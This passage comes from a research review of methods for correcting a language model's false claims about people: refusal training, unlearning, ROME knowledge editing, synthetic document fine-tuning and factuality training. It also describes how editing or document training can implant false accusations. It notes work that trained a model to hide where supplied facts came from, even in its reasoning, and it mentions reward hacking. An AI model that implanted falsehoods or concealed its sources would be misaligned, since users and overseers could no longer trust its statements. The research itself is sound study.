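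In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful advice and then break off to refuse. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own answers to harmful requests, the model soon learns to begin nearly all of them with a refusal, so developers rarely get to correct the later part of a harmful answer.

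If the same holds for refusals about people, a model trained to decline questions about Marta Elling, the invented engineer, would mainly have learned to begin with "I can't discuss" when a question is about her. If it were asked for a history of bridge failures, nothing would prompt it to begin that way, and the false misconduct claim could appear several paragraphs in. This is an extrapolation from harmful requests, which cover many topics. A person's name is a single, distinctive cue, so training might tie the refusal to it more tightly.

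Shallowness also depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues obtained a deeper effect by adding examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested training in stages on three models and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times that of standard preference training. Between positions 20 and 100, where a shallow effect would have faded, it rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal signs of recognising harmful content become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, at least when researchers read them at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. So a model may continue a bad answer even though its activations distinguish that answer from a harmless one. Deeper training may only suppress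 stored information over a longer stretch of text, and none of these results shows that it removes the information.

### Refusing to discuss some people and not others

A developer who trains a model to refuse questions about one person also has to keep it answering questions about everyone else. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, tested this on real people. They started with 2,492 people who had Wikipedia pages, had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each, and kept the 466 people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80% correctly. The model had memorized these people well, so when it stopped answering correctly, the reason was probably not a lack of knowledge.

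Liu and colleagues split the 466 people 1:9, with about 47 to "forget" and 419 to retain. They trained on half of each person's questions and tested on the other half, so the model had to extend its refusal to unseen questions about the same person.

They computed two scores from the model's accuracy before and after training:

Forget score = 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before), for the people to forget

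Retain score = accuracy after ÷ accuracy before, for everyone else

An ideal fix would score 100% on both measures. An unchanged model scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and a model that refuses to discuss anyone scores the reverse, so both models average 50%.

The simplest method trained the model to answer questions about the people to forget with one of 100 variations of "I don't know". Liu and colleagues' own method used refusals that contained the person's name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]". It also included examples made by replacing the name in a question about one person with someone else's. The target answer was a refusal if the new name belonged to a person to forget, and the original model's answer, true or not, if it belonged to a person to retain. Because the same question could require either, the model's response had to depend on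 the name.

Most versions also included a regularizer, an extra part of the training objective that discourages unwanted changes. One kind trains the model on correct answers about the people it should retain information about. The other penalises the model when its answers about those people drift from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Trained answer | Regularizer | Forget | Retain |
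|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | None | 96.46 | 3.16 |
| Refusal with name | None | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| "I don't know" | Correct answers | 89.65 | 60.58 |
| Refusal with name | Correct answers | 81.06 | 76.25 |
| "I don't know" | KL divergence | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| Refusal with name | KL divergence | 93.69 | 67.82 |

The last row had the best average, but its retain score of 67.82 means that the model lost almost a third of its correct answers about people it was not supposed to forget. Its general ability fell only slightly, with average accuracy on five unrelated tests of language and reasoning dropping from 62.49% to 60.80%.

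Whenever the researchers used a regularizer, "I don't know" spread to questions about other people more than a refusal containing the person's name did. They suggest that "I don't know" does not teach the model which people to protect. This is plausible because the answer fits a question about anybody equally well, so a model can reduce its training error by making it more likely after every biographical question. A refusal that contains the person's name at least requires the model to use the name.

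But Liu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their results only partly support it. Without a regularizer, the model trained on refusals with names refused to discuss practically everyone, presumably because it can copy any name into the same sentence. So the model also needs examples of people it should still discuss. The full method also uses swapped-name examples. Without those, but with the KL regularizer, refusals with names scored 94.44 on forgetting and 63.82 on retention, so the wording alone seems to account for about 12 of the 16 points of difference in retention. Besides the name, the two answers differ in that one claims ignorance and the other declines. Training on "I don't know anything about Marta Elling" would help separate the effect of the name from the effect of declining.

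Liu and colleagues found more spread when they trained their method on fewer people. The retain score was 28.46 when they trained on 1% of the people, which is about five, and 71.32 when they trained on 20%. They attribute this to their design, which allowed only as many retained examples as forgotten ones, so training on five people included very few counterexamples. A developer responding to a single complaint could have the same problem, but could add more retained examples if it knew they were needed.

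The forget score also fails to distinguish false claims from refusals. It counts any loss of correct answers as success, so a model that invented a new birthplace for someone would score as well as one that declined to answer.

### Other wordings, other languages and indirect questions

Some users give a nickname, write in another language, or ask about "the mayor of that town" without giving a name. A filter that looks for a name will miss an accusation against "the mayor" if the answer never names him. A trained refusal might do better, if the model links the description to the person before it answers.

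*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that covers several of these cases. It tests what a model still reveals about 200 very famous people after unlearning, using 2,879 direct questions, 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences and 6,984 harder questions of nine kinds. Some of the harder questions use aliases, some are in French, German or Spanish, and some describe the person and ask who it is. Another set tests neighbouring facts, which a model should keep. After unlearning the novelist Stephen King, for instance, a model should still correctly name the lead actor in the film of *The Shining*.

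One of the six methods compared was fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the answer "I do not know the answer", for one person at a time. The scores are averaged over 100 people and measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply, from 0 to 100.

| Test | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 76.4 | 13.4 | 18% |
| Harder questions | 77.7 | 22.8 | 29% |
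| Sentences with a blank | 85.9 | 72.7 | 85% |
| Direct questions about neighbouring facts | 85.3 | 45.6 | 53% |

The model refused most of the harder questions, though it leaked more than on direct ones. This is better than Gu and colleagues found, as such training often failed in their tests when they reworded a question. But the training had little effect on fill-in-the-blank sentences, which need the same facts but aren't phrased as questions. It also cut the model's score on neighbouring facts by nearly half. So the training seems to have taught the model something like "say 'I don't know' to questions around this topic", which leaves out other prompts for the same facts and includes questions about neighbouring ones.

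The 22.8 is an average over all nine kinds of harder question, so it does not show how far the refusal extends to translations or to indirect references. Across the methods, Jin and colleagues list questions that ask for the person's identity among the kinds that were effective at bringing back the information, but not aliases or translations. This suggests that indirect reference is a harder case than translation, at least for three widely used European languages. It is little evidence about languages that are rarer in a model's training text. The people in the benchmark are also among the most famous in the world, and for a private person a model may have much weaker links between languages, or between a name and a description.

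The results vary considerably between models. The same training had almost no effect on Phi-3 Mini, a smaller Microsoft model, whose score on direct questions fell from 47.4 to 46.6.

There are two good reasons to think that Llama still had the information about these people after refusal training. First, Jin and colleagues measured the model's error on passages about each person and found that it could predict the text about as well as before. Second, they instructed the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, without changing its weights. Its score on direct questions fell to 1.9, lower than for any method that changed the weights, even though its weights still held everything. A low score on such questions therefore cannot show that a model has lost the information.

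Other methods were much more effective on fill-in-the-blank sentences. One of them, negative preference optimization, trains the model to make its own descriptions of the person less likely. It reduced the score on those sentences from 85.9 to 33.4 and damaged neighbouring facts less than refusal training did. But Jin and colleagues' examples suggest that models trained this way tend to give a wrong answer where a refusal-trained model would decline. For a person who complained about false statements, that could be worse than leaving the model unchanged.

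Jin and colleagues also tried preference training that rewarded made-up descriptions of the person over accurate ones. This roughly halved Llama's score on a general trivia test, from 53.5 to 25.8, but barely changed its score on a broad multiple-choice exam. They interpret this as training that encourages hallucination. The effect did not appear in Phi-3 Mini, or in Llama when they used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Still, the Llama result shows that training a model to prefer a different claim over a stored one can harm its answers on subjects well beyond the person concerned.

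## Correcting a stored fact about a person

In a knowledge edit, the developer tries to replace a false claim stored in the model, whereas refusal training leaves the claim there and is meant to keep it out of answers. After a successful edit, a model that wrongly said a court had convicted someone would say what really happened. This is the closest technical equivalent of the correction that noyb's complainant asked OpenAI to make. An edit also makes it easier to test what the model has learned, because researchers can check whether answers that depend on the corrected fact also change.

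Anselm Torvik is the treasurer of Halvery, an invented town. A model outputs the claim that a court convicted him in the town's bribery trial. In fact, he reported the bribes and gave evidence, and the court convicted Dessa Quill, a building contractor.

### How an edit works

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested it on two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is Torvik, the relation is his role in the trial, and the object should change from "defendant" to "witness". ROME makes a particular new answer likely, so "witness" is a better target than "not convicted".

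In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. To find where a model retrieves a fact, Meng and colleagues ran it on a factual sentence and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and restored the recorded states one at a time to see which brought the answer back.

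The noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs look up facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of the name.

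According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME uses a default layer based on the average results, layer 6 in GPT-J, rather than repeating this search for every fact. The paper also reports surprising differences between locating facts and editing them, so a successful edit is only weak evidence that the model had stored the fact in that layer.

To edit the fact about Torvik, the developer feeds the model short texts that end in his name. At the last token of the name, the developer records the numbers that enter the second weight matrix of the chosen MLP. Their average is the "key", *k*. The developer then searches for a "value", *v*, an output from that matrix that would lead the model to complete the sentence about the trial with "witness". The search penalises changes in how the model completes "Anselm Torvik is a", so that he remains a treasurer. Finally, the developer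 changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk].

W is the matrix before the edit and W′ is the matrix after it. Wk is what the matrix produces for Torvik's key, k, before the edit, so v − Wk is the change the developer wants. C records how the numbers in keys usually vary together, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Λ is a column of numbers, and ᵀ turns the column C⁻¹k into a row. A column times a row gives a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of one another. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v.

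A toy example with two numbers per key shows how the edit affects other names. C is the identity matrix here, so it drops out of the formula. Torvik's key is (1, 0), which currently produces (2, 0), and later layers turn this into "defendant". The value for "witness" is (0, 2), so Λ is (−2, 2), and the edit adds this to the output for Torvik's key. A colleague with the key (0.1, 1) gets a tenth of the change, (−0.2, 0.2), which is probably too little to alter an answer. A key of (0, 1) gets no change. This limits the edit's effect on answers about other people, but a question that never mentions Torvik may not activate the correction either.

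Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted an edit as a success if it made the new answer more likely than the old one. In GPT-J, edits succeeded on 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely than the false one 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning did as well on the edited prompts, but for similar subjects the true answer was more likely only 10.3% of the time.

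ROME handles rewordings well, but the edited models also made up details to fit the new fact. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. A model that learned that Torvik was a witness could similarly make a new false claim about him by inventing his testimony.

### What should follow from the correction

If the correction carries its consequences, some of the model's other answers should change too:

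- Torvik served no sentence for bribery.
- The trial does not bar him from holding office.
- The person the court convicted was someone else.

The correction should not change what the model says about Torvik's birthplace or job. The model should still say that the trial took place, that a bribery conviction can bar an official from office, and that courts have convicted other officials, where this is true. The word "witness" does not identify Quill as the person the court convicted. If the model has never seen Quill's name, the most it can do is stop naming Torvik as the person convicted.

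Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences. Using facts from the database Wikidata, they prepared edits for 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit had about 19 to 27 test questions on average. They counted only edits that succeeded on the fact itself, and only test questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit.

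The table shows ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for four of their six tests, with questions about Torvik as illustrations.

| What the test checks | Illustration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a logical rule | Whom did the court convict? | 26.5% |
| The new fact combined with a fact about the new answer | Can a court sentence someone for the part Torvik played? | 37.9% |
| The edited person reached through another subject | What part did Halvery's treasurer play in the trial? | 37.7% |
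| Unrelated facts about the same person | What is Torvik's birthplace? | 37.6% |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying for the person concerned, because the model knew these facts before the edit and got most of them wrong afterwards. ROME did much better with other names for the same subject, such as "Treasurer Torvik". Accuracy on that test was at least 86.8% for every model and method.

Across models, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. The results varied a lot with the subject's fame. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. If so, facts about an obscure official might be easier to correct than facts about a celebrity. But before the edits, GPT-J could answer only about a third of the test questions for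 random subjects, so the two groups aren't fully comparable.

In a sample of 200 cases where ROME failed on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the model declined to answer in 45%, gave a different wrong answer in 34.5% and kept its original answer in 20.5%. A failed edit might therefore stop a model from saying that Torvik went to prison without making it state the truth.

### Questions that need two facts

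*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require several facts in a row. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. The researchers used chains of two to four facts, each of which GPT-J could recall on its own. They changed between one and four facts in a chain, then asked a question about the whole chain in three wordings. The model passed if it answered at least one of the three correctly.

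| GPT-J | Before editing | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the edited fact | – | 88.3% |
| Recalls every fact in the chain separately | 100% | 84.6% |
| Answers the question about the whole chain | 40.5% | 7.4% |
| Answers it with a prompt to reason in steps | 39.5% | 19.9% |

The edited model usually had all the facts it needed, so the fall from 40.5% to 7.4% was mostly a failure to combine them. To answer "May Halvery's treasurer stand for office again?", for example, the model has to work out that the treasurer is Torvik before it can use the correction, and ROME made the correction for text that contains his name. Asking for written steps helped, perhaps because the model then writes out the missing name and can look up the edited fact.

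Both papers also found that models did better when the correction stayed outside the weights. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, which beat ROME by 29 points on Llama. Zhong and colleagues stored the edits in a separate memory and had the model check each step of its reasoning against them. OpenAI relies on a similar idea when it uses web search to handle correction requests.

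These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several years old and much weaker than current ones, but newer work has not overturned them. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the hardest category and tries to solve the problem by using logical rules to work out what else to edit. For Torvik, that would mean also editing the claims about his sentence and his eligibility for office. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) again studies GPT-J, so it is more useful for understanding how ROME fails than for predicting how a modern model would respond.

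*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to newer models that fill in missing words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Only nine successful edits in one model and eight in the other had usable tests of logical consequences, and the scores were 33% and 50%. These samples are far too small to show progress, but they give no sign that the problem has gone away. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that edits can affect facts far beyond those they were meant to affect. An edit can apparently leave the claim about Torvik's prison sentence unchanged and still alter an answer about something else.

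### Questions that start from the crime

A user who doesn't know Torvik's name may ask whom the court convicted in Halvery. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in one direction, so this question would need a separate edit.

Fine-tuning has the same problem as ROME. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities. One set had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways, with the description always before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For other facts, the training sentences put the name first. When the model was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

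"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could explain part of the difference, but early Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. The models can make the reverse inference when the fact is in the prompt.

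Recent papers mostly confirm the result and explain it better. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order rather than poor learning of inverse relations, and finds that training on both orders largely removes it.

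Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that standard training still gave almost 0% accuracy when the model was tested on facts in reverse. They also trained models by showing them a sentence with a word or name hidden, then the full sentence. This raised a small Gemma 3 model's accuracy to 45% on invented celebrities, but only if the training sometimes hid the name that the model would later have to supply. The model's activations for each fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that it had stored them as separate entries.

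If that is right, a model can describe Torvik as a witness and then give his name when a user asks whom the court convicted. Each answer may accurately reflect a different stored entry, so someone judging the model's honesty could mistake an incomplete correction for a lie.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every statement has a simple inverse. A trial usually has several witnesses, so "Torvik was a witness" doesn't mean that "the witness" is always Torvik. A fair test would check whether the model stops naming him as the convicted person.

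### Training on many documents

Another way to correct a model is to train it on many documents that take the corrected fact for granted. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), because a language model writes the documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer method that edits weights directly.

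For each case, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true, including background and likely implications. A language model used this description to plan, write and revise a varied set of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web pages and putting a tag at the start of each synthetic document made the model less likely to mention the new fact in unrelated answers. For Torvik, the documents might include a report of the trial, a profile of the treasurer and the minutes of a council meeting.

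Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, their term for how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious errors, and looked for three things.

- Generality: whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. If it has learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, it should use that temperature in code for a smart oven. It should also take the hotter ovens into account when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
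- Robustness: whether the model keeps to the fact under challenge. The researchers told it that its developers had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
- Internal representation: whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements, according to a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations).

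Prompting and SDF did well on generality, while AlphaEdit did badly. When the researchers challenged the model, beliefs from prompts often collapsed, but most beliefs from SDF held. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason at greater length also had little effect on the beliefs it had learned through SDF.

This is much better than the results for ROME, but the comparison with RippleEdits isn't quite fair. An edit in RippleEdits changes one isolated fact, whereas SDF starts from a description that already includes implications. If the documents say that Torvik kept his job and served no sentence, the model does not have to infer this. Still, documents about cakes are unlikely to contain code for a smart oven, so SDF seems to spread a fact beyond the training documents.

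### Where the implanted beliefs failed

SDF was weakest on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues also found differences using a stricter test of the activations. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible but false events from before that date.

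A probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact. Slocum and colleagues note that synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe might detect traces of that difference. They included true implanted facts partly to control for such effects.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another limit, from an experiment that trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in a task to score well. The documents were meant to stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned after it learned to reward hack, but they did not. A model may therefore learn a claim from documents without that claim affecting what it learns from later training.

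SDF can have side effects too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained separate versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and tested whether the models could tell real things from fictional ones. Training on a single fact made the models worse at this, though their scores on tests of general ability barely changed. A developer might not want to correct one entry about Torvik if doing so makes the model more likely to accept invented people as real.

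They also tried to make a single model accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, by training it on documents about up to 10,000 facts. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that followed the tagged fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. These beliefs held up less well than those from ordinary SDF when users pushed back. The method could still let a company with thousands of complaints add corrections without retraining the model each time.

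### Whether an inconsistent model has beliefs

The evidence from edits makes it hard to define honesty as a match between a model's statements and what it internally treats as true. Suppose the edited model describes Torvik as only a witness, then names him as the person the court convicted. The two answers contradict each other, so it is hard to tell what the model treats as true, or whether either answer is a lie.

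The objection also applies to models that haven't been edited. GPT-4's answers about celebrities and their parents were inconsistent even though no one had edited those facts. If belief requires a single, coherent picture of the world, much of what a language model says may be neither honest nor dishonest.

One reply is to treat belief as a matter of degree. Slocum and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who holds that having a belief roughly means behaving in ways the belief would explain. On this view, a model that uses a fact in unrelated tasks, defends it and represents it like other known facts believes it more deeply than one that only repeats a sentence. People are inconsistent too. Someone may know about Torvik's role in the trial but fail to connect it with a question about "the treasurer", and most people would call that a memory lapse.

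This reply works only for clear cases. If a model gives the same account of Torvik in every wording and task, then contradicts it when a user offers a reason to, that is grounds to suspect dishonesty. But if its answers vary even when nobody is pressing it, it has no settled belief to compare them with. The model that used the false law of gravity in one setting and rejected it in another probably had no settled belief.

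A model's behaviour also can't show whether it believes a claim or is convincingly pretending to. Sutradhar and Roger checked how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while a model answered. These words appeared clearly when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but not when the trained model did so. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the fact.

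### What a successful edit shows about honesty

ROME's formula works the same way whether the new fact is true or false. The value *v* is whatever output produces the answer the developer has chosen, so the same steps can make the model call Torvik a witness or Pierre Curie a doctor. Most of the edits in these studies inserted falsehoods, so that researchers could be sure the model did not already know the answer. A successful edit shows that a developer can change what a model says and, if the edit goes deep enough, what it treats as true, but not that the model has become more inclined to say what it treats as true.

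A model could be honest while repeating an implanted falsehood. If someone used SDF to teach it that a court convicted Torvik, and it then repeated this in every setting, its statements would match its beliefs. The false facts that the stricter probes missed were plausible events that conflicted with little of the model's other knowledge. A false claim that an obscure official was convicted fits that description, so SDF might implant the accusation as deeply as the correction. Meng and colleagues warn that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation.

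Some training of this kind may also make a model less open about its own knowledge. When Sutradhar and Roger's original model went along with a false fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. They then trained the model further, rewarding it only if it acted as though the fact were true and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. This made the model look more convinced, but they caution that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust. A model trained this way to correct claims about Torvik could state the truth about him and still present a supplied correction as something it already knew.

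Outsiders may be able to detect some edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal the edited layer and the relation the edit concerned. An investigator could use this pattern to detect a change to a fact about Torvik's role in the trial, but would still need the court record to know whether the change was a correction or a smear.

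## Whether accuracy training on biographies carries over to other subjects

Accuracy training is the most likely of the five kinds of fix to make a model more truthful on other subjects. Researchers often use biographies for it because most facts about a public figure are undisputed and Wikipedia covers many of them, so software can check a biography with little human help. There is good evidence that this training reduces false claims about people outside the training set. Few studies have tested its effect on other subjects, and their results are mixed.

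### Training on pairs of biographies

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) developed a method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that several later papers build on. They chose 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, and had a language model write ten short biographies of each. The model's word choice is partly random, so the ten versions contain different mistakes. GPT-3.5 then split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".

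The researchers scored the claims with FActScore, an automatic measure of the percentage of a text's claims that a reference source supports. A small language model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. A biography with 14 supported claims out of 20 scores 70%.

The researchers also tried a score that needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question ("What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"), a model answered it 20 times, and software grouped the answers that matched. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so if 18 of the 20 answers were "cello", the claim would score 90%. This measures how consistent the model's answers are, and consistent answers tend to be correct but aren't always.

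Ten biographies make 45 possible pairs. In each pair, Tian and colleagues marked the biography with the higher score as the better one and dropped ties. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a prompt *x*, a better biography *b* and a worse one *w*, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(P(*b* | *x*) / P₀(*b* | *x*)) − log(P(*w* | *x*) / P₀(*w* | *x*))]).

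P is the probability the model now gives a biography, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much training may change the model. Training reduces the loss by making the better biography more likely relative to the worse one.

At the start, P equals P₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the better biography about 148 times as likely as before and the worse one about 148 times less likely. The logarithms are then about 5 and −5, so the bracket is about 10 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

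Truth affects this formula only through the choice of which biography counts as better. The model can reduce its loss by using any difference between the two, including length, style or the kinds of fact they mention. Tian and colleagues found that the trained models wrote in simpler sentences and a less conversational tone.

### Results for people outside the training set

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the share of correct claims about the 59 test people rose from 70.1% to 89.5%. False claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0 on average, while correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1, so the model wasn't just saying less. When the model was trained on its own confidence instead, the share rose to 84.6%, but biographies had slightly fewer correct claims than before training.

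The baseline was a model already trained to write biographies by imitating examples. In Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained as a general assistant, the share of correct claims rose less, from 74.8% to 83.1%.

Tian and colleagues also paid people to check biographies from the older Llama-1. The human checkers found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, while FActScore, the automatic measure, showed a rise from 66.9% to 92.1%. FActScore's figures were 7 to 9 points too high, but the size of the improvement was about right.

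These results show that training on biographies of some people improves accuracy about others, at least among the well-known. Tian and colleagues also report gains in medicine, where the share of correct claims in Llama-2's answers rose from 63.5% to 78.3%. But those gains came from separate training on questions about 150 medical conditions, tested on 50 others. They show that the method works in medicine when developers train on medicine, not whether biography training would have helped.

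A model with a good FActScore can also still make a serious false accusation, because the score counts all false claims equally. If a 20-claim biography of Marta Elling, the invented engineer, contains one false claim, it scores 95% whether the error is her year of birth or a claim that she lost her licence for misconduct. The score doesn't account for what a biography leaves out either, so *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall, the share of relevant facts that a text includes, as well as the share of its claims that are correct.

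A private person usually has no Wikipedia page, so a developer would need another source or have to rely on the model's own confidence. Relying on confidence may work poorly outside the major languages. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested confidence scores in eight languages and found that the scores only weakly separated true claims from false ones in the languages with less training text.

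### A direct test on other kinds of question

Yuan and colleagues trained models only on biographies and then tested them on other tasks. They used the names of very popular people and about 2,750 pairs of biographies for each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training, they tested each model on four kinds of prompt:

- 44 requests for biographies of other people.
- 100 requests for explanations of open topics, such as the company Hypermarcas.
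- 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize).
- 946 short factual questions, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

The table gives the results for DPO. The scores for biographies and open topics are FActScores, and the other two are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
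|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.37 | 91.94 | 82.11 | 87.35 |
| Open topics | 69.14 | 72.32 | 60.37 | 62.37 |
| False premises | 82.91 | 56.01 | 22.99 | 36.18 |
| Short questions | 74.29 | 70.21 | 68.09 | 65.11 |

The open topics best test whether the training carries over to other subjects, because the model still writes a long factual answer. Both models improved slightly on them. In Llama-3, the share of unsupported claims fell by about 41% in biographies but by only about 10% on open topics. With 100 prompts, a gain of two or three points could partly be chance. But Yuan and colleagues also tried four other preference-training methods, and the score on open topics rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and method. So biography training probably helps a little with other subjects when the task stays the same.

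The example questions for the other two tests are about people, so mainly the form of the question changes, not the subject. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten combinations. In a further Llama-2 experiment, it fell sharply as the researchers added more pairs of biographies, so a shortage of training data did not cause the drop. Some of the lost accuracy could come from models abstaining more often rather than making more errors.

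The false-premise questions come closest to testing honesty. A model that has stored the fact that Einstein won the 1921 prize may still answer a question about why he won "the 1922 prize" without correcting the date. Its score would be the same if it didn't know the right date. Still, Llama-3 lost almost 27 points on these questions while its biographies became more accurate, which is the clearest sign in these results that honesty and biographical accuracy need not improve together.

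Llama-2's score on the same questions rose by 13 points. It rose under all five methods, whereas Llama-3's fell under four of them. The one method that did not lower Llama-3's score made its biographies less accurate. The difference between the models has no obvious explanation, though Llama-2 started from a very low score, which left it far more room to improve and much less room to fall. Even after training, Llama-2 handled fewer of these questions correctly than Llama-3 did.

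### Why the effect was so small

Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results to shallow training. To test this, they had the trained Llama-2 write answers, then checked how the original model ranked each token given the same preceding text. They counted a token as shifted if the two models ranked it differently. Shifted tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in answers on open topics, where the trained model mostly wrote what the original would have written.

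This is good evidence about open topics, but Yuan and colleagues extend the diagnosis too far. They compared biographies only with open topics, where accuracy rose slightly. Llama-3 lost 27 points on false-premise questions, which is too large a drop for a model that has barely changed. The training must have altered its behaviour in a way the researchers did not intend, for example by making it more likely to supply details about anyone the question names.

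To remedy this, they added training pairs about single facts. They took claims from the training biographies and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true or false. When its answers to a claim varied, they made the claim into a pair, with the correct verdict as the better answer. For Llama-3 trained with DPO, adding about 2,060 such pairs raised the score on false premises from 56.01 to 67.30, still well below the original 82.91, and the score on short questions from 70.21 to 77.27. But the score on open topics fell back to 69.49, close to its original level.

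Practice with short answers may explain much of this. When Yuan and colleagues instead added trivia questions about the same famous people, Llama-3 did just as well on short questions (77.90) but worse on false premises (50.21). Training a model to judge whether statements are true seems to help it reject false premises, plausibly because the two tasks are similar. The results fit the idea that models improve most on the kind of answer they practise. A developer who wants a model to challenge false accusations in users' questions should probably include such questions in training.

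### Accurate texts that make a model less accurate

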